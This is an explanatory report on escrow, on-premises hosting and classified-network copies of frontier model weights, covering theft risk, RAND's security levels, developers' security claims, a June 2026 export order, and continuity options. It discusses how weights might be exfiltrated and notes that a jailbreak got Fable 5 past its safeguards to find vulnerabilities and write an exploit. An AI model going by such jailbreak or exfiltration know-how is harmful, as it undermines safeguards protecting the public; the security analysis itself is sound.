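# Extra copies of frontier model weights: escrow, on-premises hosting and classified networks

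## What model weights are and who already holds them

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Most users reach them over the internet, with the model running on machines owned by the developer or a cloud company. An organisation that builds its work around such a model could lose access to it if the developer fails or withdraws the model, or if a government orders the developer to switch it off.

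Governments and companies that want continuity, meaning the ability to keep using a model through such an interruption, can ask for several arrangements. In escrow, a third party holds a copy of the weights and releases it only on agreed conditions. With on-premises or sovereign hosting, the model runs at the customer's site or inside its country. Some governments also install models on classified networks, which carry secret information and stay separate from the internet.

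Escrow, on-premises hosting and classified networks all put an extra copy of the model's weights in another place. Their benefit comes entirely from that copy, but it also creates a danger, because anyone who steals a working copy has the model. How much danger one more copy adds depends partly on how many copies already exist and how well their holders guard them.

### The file

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies those by its weights through many layers, and estimates how likely each possible next fragment of text is. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly, using a vast quantity of text, until the estimates become good. Nobody has to understand the weights to use them. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, described them as "massive matrices", or very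 large grids of numbers.

To run the weights, a person also needs enough computing power and the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers are multiplied together. Neither is much of a barrier for a capable thief. RAND, an American research organisation, points out in its 2024 report on securing model weights that the architecture is far smaller than the weights and harder to keep secret, and that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights anyway.

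The file is big by household standards and small by those of a data centre. Suppose a model has one trillion weights (engineers also call them parameters) and stores each in one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

The file doubles to two terabytes at two bytes per weight and shrinks to 500 gigabytes at half a byte. One ordinary drive can hold a file of any of these sizes. Frontier models seem to be somewhat larger than this example. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report refers to "multi-terabyte model weights".

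The size of model weights helps the defender because large files take longer to steal over a network. A terabyte takes a little over 13 minutes to copy over a link that carries ten billion bits a second. If the defender caps outgoing traffic at ten megabytes a second, the same theft takes about 28 hours, during which somebody may notice. Anthropic lists limits of this kind first among its security controls for weights, but they don't stop a person from carrying the weights out on a drive.

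A copy of the file works as well as the original because it contains the same numbers. The owner still has the original after someone copies it, so they may not notice the theft. The thief avoids nearly all of the expense, because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites 2024 figures that put reported training costs at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the estimated running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

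The owner of a model cannot recall a copy of its weights. Deleting one copy leaves the others intact, and the owner cannot confirm that a stranger has deleted theirs. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

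### Access and possession

A customer of a developer's service never has access to the weights. The customer sends text to a model running on someone else's machine and receives text back. The developer can watch the traffic, refuse requests, and close the account.

An incident from April 2026 shows the difference between having access to a model and possessing its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that 186-page document, recounts that contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including one called Mythos Preview. That model was accessible to them for roughly two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Anthropic could shut off the contractors' access because they did not possess the weights. If they had copied the weights,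 shutting off access would not have stopped them from running the models.

Many of a model's safeguards are also outside the file. According to the same account, two of Anthropic's products, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, have identical weights. Fable 5 comes with broader classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones, while Mythos 5 is available only to invited users. Anyone who holds the weights of either product can run the model without the classifiers. Some safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests, but Thiergart lists the removal of that training among the main consequences of theft.

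Holding a copy of the weights appeals to customers who want continuity. A copy that the developer can't switch off will keep working if the developer goes bankrupt, but also if the developer discovers that the customer is misusing it. Any arrangement that keeps a remote off switch gives the customer less continuity.

### Owner, host, administrator, key holder

Custody of model weights means physical or technical control over a copy. It involves several roles, which one organization may fill alone or several may share, so a contract needs to specify more than who has the weights.

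The owner has the legal rights in the weights and decides who may use them. The host supplies the building and the machines that store a copy. The administrator can log in to those machines with high privileges, install software and change settings. The key holder has the secret needed to decrypt a copy.

A developer that runs a model in its own data centre fills all the roles itself. When it rents machines from a cloud company, the developer remains the owner and the cloud company becomes the host. The two usually share administration, with the developer's engineers managing the model's software and the cloud company's engineers managing the layers beneath it. On a government site, the host might be a ministry and the administrator a contractor employed by neither the ministry nor the developer.

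Encryption protects a copy of the weights best when the copy is idle. An escrow agent that holds an encrypted drive but no key cannot run the model, and a burglar who takes the drive gets nothing usable. An agent that also holds the key has everything except legal title. Encryption protects a running copy less, because an ordinary machine has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and an administrator with enough privileges can then try to read them from memory. Special hardware is designed to prevent this. Legal ownership offers the least protection. It entitles the developer to sue after a theft, which is useful against a large company with assets but does very little against a foreign intelligence service.

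### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report sets out a scale, from SL1 to SL5, for how well a system can protect model weights from attackers. Developers, critics and governments now use it as common shorthand. RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five grades of capability, and defined each level by the grade of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. It then listed the minimum measures a system at each level would need.

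| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs; encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying; more than one person approves sensitive access |
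| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders who misuse their legitimate access, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It does require the organisation to gather all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems, which RAND treats as a precondition for many of the other controls. Every arrangement for continuity works against this requirement by putting copies on more systems.

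RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would suffice against everybody to thinking that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In mid-2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which defines the level by attackers whose expertise runs "years ahead of the public state of the art".

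RAND also says that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A claim that a company "is at SL3" is therefore a judgement, usually made by an outsider.

### What developers say they meet

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies and found in each a commitment to secure the weights of more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. Because these commitments cover what a developer will do at some future threshold, a customer can't tell from them which attackers the company can stop today.

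In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had put its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard into effect for the release of Claude Opus 4. The standard covers attacks by criminal hackers, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not by state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these as insiders with standing access, or the ability to request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

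Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are easy to confuse, but they treat insiders differently. Reducing insider risk is a key goal of SL3, whereas ASL-3 doesn't cover theft by the insiders best placed to steal model weights. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

Later documents take roughly the same position. The February 2026 risk report says that defending against sophisticated insiders and state attackers requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". By the blogger's account, the August report again leaves both kinds of attacker out of scope and adds that no frontier developer meets that standard. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with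 RAND SL4" once models can stand in for scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone.

Outside estimates are similar. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. Thiergart also mentioned that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' laptops, which would fail RAND's storage rule for SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the Mythos models appeared, puts the frontier companies at broadly SL3. RAND's follow-up report on protecting research insights says only that most developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. None of these estimates is an audit, but none of the sources, including the developer, places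 today's copies at a level that would stop a determined state. A government that asks for its own copy should compare its site with the security that existing copies actually have.

### Who serves the models now

Claude has the clearest public record. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists its models and the services that carry them. Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable released model, was available directly from Anthropic and through the clouds of Amazon (Bedrock), Google (Vertex) and Microsoft (Azure). Claude Gov, a variant for national security work, ran in two further Amazon clouds, one for Secret and one for Top Secret information. Three outside companies, one of which develops a rival model, were therefore already carrying Claude without any escrow agreement.

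GPT has had at least one large outside host since 2023, when Microsoft began selling OpenAI's models through Azure. Google both develops Gemini and runs its own cloud, so a copy in a Google data centre adds no outside holder. But in 2025 Google began offering Gemini on hardware that customers can install on their own premises, including machines with no internet connection.

The hosts' names are public, but the number of sites (separately administered locations that hold a copy) mostly isn't. Cloud companies publish the regions where customers can call each model, and Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, used those lists to infer that Claude's weights are stored in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. The inference is reasonable but imprecise. A region can contain several data centres, and a provider can accept a request in one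 region and process it in another, so the lists don't show how many sites there are. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied to the post that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka argued more broadly that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies, but an executive at a cloud company could give such spies unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could then extract the weights. Habryka put the chance of an attempt at any of the three companies in the following year at about 6%.

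Anthropic's side first answered that its policy didn't cover this threat, which would mean counting senior people at a cloud company as "insiders". Habryka found that an odd use of the word. An Anthropic employee later narrowed the claim. He said he counted partners' staff who have physical access, but no authorised access to the weights, as attackers the company does defend against, and he believed the defence was good. The design of some cloud servers lends this some support. Amazon says that its Nitro servers give none of its employees, however privileged, a way to read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap in that claim. Habryka replied that people who can physically handle hardware have a long record of defeating its security. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the people who could settle it say they can't discuss the details.

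The number of places that hold model weights is growing. Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres to its safety roadmap of October 2026 because its own construction programme is speeding up. According to the blogger's account of the August report, the company thinks the attack surface expands as new computing capacity arrives from providers of uneven security maturity.

An escrow or sovereign copy of a widely sold model is therefore rarely the second copy. An escrow agent appointed for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 would have been at least the fourth outside company to hold the weights, and outsiders don't know how many sites already held them. But for a model that the developer uses only internally, a deposit with an escrow agent could well be the first copy to leave the developer's control. Anthropic's inventory includes several such models and lists no outside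 service for any of them.

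## Finding out which interruption the customer fears and whether a copy would help

A customer who asks for a copy of a model usually says they want continuity, which could mean protection from many kinds of interruption. Interruptions differ in who causes them, how much warning there is and how long they last. A copy that fully solves one can be useless against another, so whoever decides on the request should first ask the customer which interruption they fear.

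### Ways to lose a model

A developer can go bankrupt and stop paying for the machines that run its model. It can also retire the version a customer uses, raise prices, ration its service when chips are short, or close an account in a dispute over terms. A government can order the developer to stop serving certain people. A cut cable, a cyberattack or a war can bring down the network between the customer and the data centre.

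Customers routinely lose access to a model because the provider retires it. GitHub's Copilot coding assistant offers models from several developers. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop six of them on 1 September, which gave customers 32 days to move. The six included Claude Opus 4.6, which had been Anthropic's most capable released model as recently as February. The notice covered only Copilot, so customers may have been able to buy the same models elsewhere for longer.

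Either side can start a contract dispute. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026 after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

Leicht's policy essay *Import Imperatives* sorts the risks for a country that buys its AI from abroad into three levels. The importer can get gouged, meaning prices go up or next year's contract no longer includes the full-strength model. It can get pinched, meaning the supplier throttles the service, perhaps to prop up prices, as the OPEC countries do with oil, or to free computing power for training runs or customers at home. Or the exporter can cut the importer off altogether, which Leicht compares to the case of Russia.

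Leicht recommends a different remedy for each level. Customers can guard against gouging with contracts that avoid lock-in and software that lets them swap one model for another. A country can guard against pinching by getting computing power from many places, such as the Gulf, Norway and local data centres, and perhaps by controlling some itself. No remedy fully removes the risk of a cut-off, but a country can soften the effect by running its most sensitive applications in secure national data centres, under suitable contracts with developers, and by keeping a weaker model from an allied developer such as France's Mistral in reserve. Leicht warns against mismatches, such as building an independent industry to address worries about prices, which don't require one, or relying on a price clause that does little against a cut-off.

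The scheme covers only what exporters do on purpose, so it leaves out bankruptcies and broken cables. Leicht also wrote it before June 2026, when the United States imposed a cut-off that lasted eighteen days. Leicht had called a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to invited users. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, the company received an export control directive covering both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

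The directive was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models. These included access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, even foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

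Lawyers found the order strange. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the department had consistently held that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export, so long as no technology or source code is transferred. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and industry relied on them. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it to require licences worldwide.

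Accounts of the motive for the order differ in emphasis. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and said other companies' public models could find the same flaws. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports of a warning from Amazon's chief executive and of worries about Chinese access. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a congressional hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

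Americans lost access to both models even though the order did not bar them from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Some press reports got this wrong. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that only users outside the United States lost the models, which contradicts Anthropic's statements of 12 and 30 June. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running for everyone.

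The government relaxed the order in two steps. In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5, presumably because the government could name its users. In a third letter on 30 June, the government said a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after adding a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99%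 of the time.

The episode is good evidence of how fast access can end. It is much weaker evidence of how badly an organisation would suffer from losing a model it had relied on for years, because Fable 5 was three days old and a slightly older model was available to replace it.

### The copies on other companies' machines

Other companies also held Fable 5, so June was a natural test of whether an extra copy keeps a service running. On launch day AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered the model through its Bedrock service in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. If a copy of the weights in Europe were enough to protect European customers, the Stockholm region should have kept serving the model.

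Customers who used Fable 5 through cloud providers lost access too. Amazon announced in a status notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". When Anthropic brought the model back, it promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". Services built on the model lost it too. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across every version of Copilot on the evening of the order, but its customers kept the other Claude models.

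The files probably never moved. Amazon revoked access, and nothing in its notice mentions deletion. By 1 July the model was answering requests on Bedrock again, as a developer confirmed in Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The likeliest reading is that working copies sat on machines in several places for almost three weeks while nobody outside could use them. (The Stockholm copy is itself an inference from Amazon's list of regions.)

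An extra host gives continuity only if it can and will keep serving the model when the developer asks it to stop. Amazon had a contract with Anthropic and was subject to the same government. A customer who wanted protection from this kind of order would need a copy that neither the developer nor an American cloud company administers, which is a much bigger request than hosting in a nearby data centre.

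### How Europe and others responded

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that measures of this kind "should not be discriminatory against partners". Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission saw the episode as further proof that Europe needs more technological sovereignty. Earlier in June, the Commission had proposed laws to build up Europe's own cloud, AI and chip industries.

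Austria went further. On 28 June its government released a letter from Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. Pröll proposed exploring the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic within the EU, and offered legal certainty, market access and capital (The Express Tribune, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, 2026, citing Reuters). He did not explain how this could happen and admitted that people would doubt it was possible.

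The doubts are reasonable. While the order was in force, sending the weights to Vienna would itself have required an export licence. Afterwards Anthropic could open a European subsidiary and put machines there, but the parent company would still have to obey American orders, as the Stockholm region shows. The proposal would make more difference if Anthropic moved its headquarters, staff and training to Europe, but nothing public suggests that it was considering this, and the US government would probably intervene.

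An American company with employees in Canada sued the Commerce Department, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's legal powers. The order also prompted a European Parliament hearing on 14 July, where a Dutch member said the transatlantic partnership was "not as solid as we always expected" (White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

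This could happen again. Kessler told Congress that letters of this type don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He added that AI companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of models if they don't follow the voluntary process in a June executive order. That process lets developers show new models to the government before release. Anthropic has since promised the government expanded early access to some future models, which may make surprises less likely but also gives the government an earlier chance to object.

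### Testing a local copy against each interruption

The table shows how much a copy of the weights would help a customer during an interruption. It assumes the most favourable case, in which the customer already holds the copy on its own machines and no one else can switch it off.

| Interruption | Does the local copy keep working? | What the customer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Network loss | Yes, if the site has its own power and staff | Updates until the connection returns |
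| Insolvency | Yes, if the customer's right to use it survives | New versions, repairs and support |
| Retirement of a version | Yes, if the licence lasts beyond the retirement date | Support for the old version |
| Price rise or capacity squeeze | Yes, up to the capacity of the customer's own chips | More chips; control over the next licence fee |
| Contract dispute | Technically yes, lawfully only if the licence allows it | A supplier willing to help |
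| Government order | Technically yes, lawfully perhaps not | Legal certainty, updates, possibly chips |

Network loss is the clearest case for a copy. A ship or embassy that loses its connection, or a country whose undersea cables are cut, can't reach a remote model however good its contract is. But the copy has to run without any outside connection. If the software checks a licence server over the internet every day, it will stop working within a day of losing the network.

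If the developer becomes insolvent, the customer needs not only a copy of the weights but also engineers who can run the model, the software around it and the legal right to keep using it. The customer may not need the copy, because a failed developer's weights are valuable and a buyer might keep the service running. The copy would help between the failure and the sale, or if no buyer appears.

The retirement of model versions deserves more attention than it gets. An organisation that has spent months checking one version for a medical or financial task may want to keep using exactly that version, and a copy of the weights would allow this. But a promise to keep the version running for two more years could give the customer the same result without anyone moving the weights.

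Capacity shows how much a copy leaves out. Take a model whose weights fill one terabyte. The weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run them. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes:

8 chips × 141 gigabytes = 1,128 gigabytes

A server with eight of these chips can therefore hold the model once, with 128 gigabytes left for the text it is processing, which is enough to serve a small group of people at a time. A ministry or a bank would need many such servers, and if it already owned them, it could also run other models on them. A customer who fears rationing should therefore buy or reserve computing power before seeking a copy of the weights. Leicht similarly says that countries can't stockpile AI capability.

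A government order is the hardest case. A disconnected copy on a customer's own machine would have kept running through June 2026, but whether the customer could lawfully have used it depends on export rules for models held abroad. Once an order is in force, the customer can no longer lawfully receive a copy without a licence, and an escrow agent that releases one to a foreign customer could be committing the export that the order forbids.

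Customers who want a copy to escape export controls may find that remote access is easier to defend in court. The weakest part of the June order was the idea that remote use is an export. A Harvard Law Review essay on the order argues that recent regulations suggest otherwise, because the department has traditionally used the word "release" only for handing over an artifact of the technology, with source code as the main example. Weights are much more like source code than a chat session is. Throwing out the order on this ground would therefore make foreign customers' remote access safer without protecting their copies.

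A copy also keeps the safeguards it had when it was made until someone updates them. Within three weeks of the Amazon report, Anthropic had trained a new classifier and deployed it for every Fable 5 user. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days to spot misuse. On a disconnected site, somebody would have to deliver the new classifier by hand, and Anthropic could not see the prompts. The customer might count this as a benefit, but the developer and the people a misused model could harm would not.

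### What a customer can get without a copy

The cheapest protection is a tested substitute model. In June, a customer whose software could switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 lost some quality but kept working. Preparing the substitute after an outage starts will make the outage much longer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, lists the preparation needed. The customer has to find every tool that calls the model, including tools that upgrade automatically to the newest version or reach it under another name. It should then check whether the substitute meets its own validation rules, its promises to clients and its limits on where data may go.

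A second supplier extends the protection to bankruptcy, price rises and disputes, since two developers are unlikely to fail or fall out with the same customer at the same time. It protects less against government action. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, while Fable 5 was off, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A customer with contracts at both companies would have been unable to use the newest model from either. Diversification still helped because older models from both remained available, but a customer whose suppliers are all under one government remains exposed to that government's decisions.

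The usual answer to this is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The customer can keep it on its own machines, no developer can switch it off, and it adds no theft risk because its weights aren't secret. But Leicht describes open models as "usually a generation behind" in capability. In December 2026 the best of them are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public models by some months.

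How much that gap matters depends on the task. When Anthropic tried to reproduce the findings in the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. This was an easy test, because Anthropic wanted to show that the jailbreak revealed nothing special, and even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration. Much office work is similarly easy. Customers should test the fallback on their own tasks, such as reading insurance claims, because a general ranking doesn't show whether it can do them.

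Leicht doubts that open models are a dependable way to get frontier capability. American developers struggle to earn money from strong models they give away, and Chinese developers may stop publishing theirs once other countries depend on them. This is a fair objection to relying on future releases, but it doesn't apply to models a customer has already downloaded.

Contracts can deal with the slower interruptions. Cloud companies sell reserved capacity, a fixed amount of processing that the customer pays for whether or not it is used, which helps when other customers are crowding the service. Longer notice helps when a model is retired. On a small scale, GitHub's list shows that it kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 available to individual subscribers on annual plans after withdrawing it from everyone else. A large customer can ask for a year's notice, or for a named version to stay available until a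 fixed date. Neither clause would help if a government ordered the developer to stop.

To prepare for that day, a customer needs a promise from the government itself. Leicht proposes framework agreements between governments and developers that would set out what the importing state receives and give guarantees to its private companies. Existing deals fall short of this. Most of OpenAI's agreements with individual countries are limited in scope, and a broader technology deal between Britain and the United States had stalled when Leicht wrote. The EU is working on its side of the problem. Lucilla Sioli, director of the European AI Office, told the July hearing that a new action plan contains "a blueprint to organize access to the models", including the choice of trusted users.

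The organisations on the list attached to the letter of 26 June got Mythos 5 back days before anyone else, which shows the value of such a guarantee. All of them were American. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its international partners, even though they had passed its own vetting. They also needed the exporting government's trust, in writing, before the crisis. Even then, the government could presumably withdraw an exemption by letter, just as it had restricted the model.

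### What financial regulators require

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. A model that a bank rents over the internet to screen payments would very likely count as such a service.

The strategy must cover the provider's failure, a decline in the quality of the service and the end of the contract. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory obligations or harming its clients. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. The contract must include an adequate transition period during which the provider keeps serving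 the firm.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, asks for much the same in its 2021 supervisory statement on outsourcing. It expects firms to prepare for both planned exits and "stressed" ones, such as an exit after the provider's insolvency. Firms may bring the work in-house, switch provider or use any other method that works. The regulator also tells them to consider temporary measures, such as escrow.

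Neither set of rules requires a bank to hold a copy of a model's weights, and a bank can satisfy both with a substitute that it has tested. However, plans that rely on a contractual transition period assume that the provider is free to keep serving. In June 2026, Anthropic switched its models off on the evening the order arrived, and no contract clause could have given its customers another month. A bank that takes the stressed exit seriously should therefore rehearse one with no notice, in which the model stops working on a Friday evening.

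### Access or possession

Many people who think about this professionally would rather have access than weights. Leicht advises countries that can't build frontier models to combine some weaker models of their own with varied agreements to use the best foreign ones. The reasoning is that AI is valuable while it is running and current. A model needs chips every hour it works, and a better one replaces it within months. A country that uses its political influence to get one model's weights is left with an ageing model, while its competitors use each new release. Access also leaves the weights where they are, so nobody has to guard another site.

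The reply is that someone else always controls access. The customers who lost Fable 5 in June had done nothing wrong, and the developer that switched it off disagreed with the order. Agreements stop working when they conflict with what a government regards as national security, which is when a foreign ministry or an army most needs its systems. It would then be better off with an old model that still runs than with a new one it can't use. Leicht accepts part of this, which is why the essay's remedies for a cut-off include secure national infrastructure for the most sensitive applications.

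I find the reply convincing for a narrow class of uses, but it proves less than it seems to.

The right comparison for a frontier copy is an open-weight model on the same machines, rather than an empty server, because the customer could get the open-weight model for free.

The comparison can be put in numbers. Suppose that open-weight models lag the frontier by six months (an illustrative figure, because the lag varies by task) and that the developer delivers a fresh frontier copy every twelve months. For the first six months after each delivery, the copy is better than anything the customer could download. For the next six it is no better. If the interruption comes at a random moment, the chance that the copy is still ahead is:

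6 months of lead ÷ 12 months between deliveries = 50%

Delivering a new copy every three months would keep the customer ahead of the free open models while service continues, but it would require four transfers a year of a file that thieves want. Deliveries stop when an interruption starts, and the open models then catch up within six months, even if the last copy arrived the day before.

Some customers have reasons to value the copy beyond that. A defence ministry may refuse to run a Chinese model at all, which leaves it with weaker open models and a longer lag. A hospital may have validated one particular version and be unable to switch quickly. Open releases could also stop, as Leicht fears, and a frozen frontier copy would then keep its lead for longer. A customer with one of these reasons can state it for the developer to check. Without one, the customer is mostly asking for a few months'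 lead over open models during an emergency, and it should have to show what it would do with that lead that it could not do with a downloaded model.

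## Placing weights in escrow

A customer with a good reason for wanting a copy of a frontier model's weights can have an escrow agent hold it at first, and keep using the ordinary service in the meantime.

Companies have used escrow for software for decades. A software developer usually gives customers object code, which computers run, and keeps the source code, which programmers read and change. Raymond (2007), in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, compares object code to a finished meal and source code to the recipe. If the chef dies, a customer with the recipe can find another chef. The developer therefore deposits its source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer if the developer can no longer maintain the program.

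The practice has become much rarer. Contreras (2022), in *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*, reprints part of a 2018 guide by Heather Meeker, who gives several reasons. Substitutes for abandoned software are easier to find, many engineers doubt that deposits work, and it is "nearly impossible" to capture a cloud service properly in an escrow. The last reason applies directly to frontier models, because most customers use them as cloud services.

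### What changes when the deposit is a model

A customer with a software escrow normally already runs the program on its own machines. If the developer fails, the customer loses repairs and updates but can keep working while it waits for the source code. A customer who uses a model over the internet has no copy to run, so if the service stops, they lose access to the model at least until the deposit arrives.

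Raymond compares the weights to a meal, and the training data, training code and developer's know-how to the recipe. A customer who receives the weights can run the model and perhaps adjust it with some further training, but can't make the developer's next version.

As of December 2026, no frontier developer is publicly known to have agreed to place its main weights in escrow for customers. Private agreements may exist, since companies rarely publish such contracts. The nearest public parallel is Microsoft's April 2025 promise to store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland. European partners would get the legal rights to use the code if a court required Microsoft to suspend its services. The promise doesn't mention model weights, so it gives no assurance about the OpenAI models offered on Microsoft's cloud.

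Other public agreements leave the developer in control. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, its contract with the US defence department limits deployment to the cloud and keeps OpenAI's safety software working and its security-cleared staff "in the loop". OpenAI would lose these controls if it released a deposit of its weights. The major American developers also let the Commerce Department test models before release, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026, but this gives customers no claim on the weights.

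Lawyers seem to have adjusted to this. *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns customers that they may not be able to take a provider's model elsewhere and suggests asking for substitutes, including their training data, prompt library, quality tests and records of the system's performance. A customer with all of these can set up a competing model much faster.

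Some "model escrow" offers cover a customer's fine-tuned version, which is a model trained further on the customer's own examples. Customers should check what such a deposit contains. Fine-tuning often produces a small file of adjustments that does nothing without the original weights. Otherwise it produces a complete new set of weights, and depositing that set hands over nearly everything in the original. Escrow of a fine-tuned version therefore works well when the original is an open-weight model. For a closed model, the deposit either lacks the original weights the customer needs or requires the developer's consent to include a complete set.

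Products built on someone else's model have a related gap, which Meeker calls the flow-down problem. A company that sells legal software built on Claude can deposit its own code, but it has no right to deposit Claude, so its customers could receive the whole deposit and still have a product that doesn't work.

### Making a deposit that works

In a typical escrow, the developer, the customer and the agent sign one agreement covering what the developer deposits, how often it updates the deposit, and when the agent may release it. In a two-party version, the developer signs with the agent alone and supplies a list of customers who may make claims. The customer usually pays the fees, partly because a developer that is running out of money may stop paying them.

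The weights are only one part of a usable deposit.

| Item | What it does | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned | There is no model to run |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into fragments and gives each a number | The model produces nonsense |
| Serving code | Spreads the model over many chips and handles requests | Engineers have to write a replacement |
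| Configuration | Sets number formats, length limits and standing instructions | The model behaves differently from the version the customer checked |
| Safety filters | Screen requests and answers | The customer gets a model with fewer safeguards |
| Hardware specification | Lists the chips, memory, network and drivers needed | The customer may buy machines that can't run the model |

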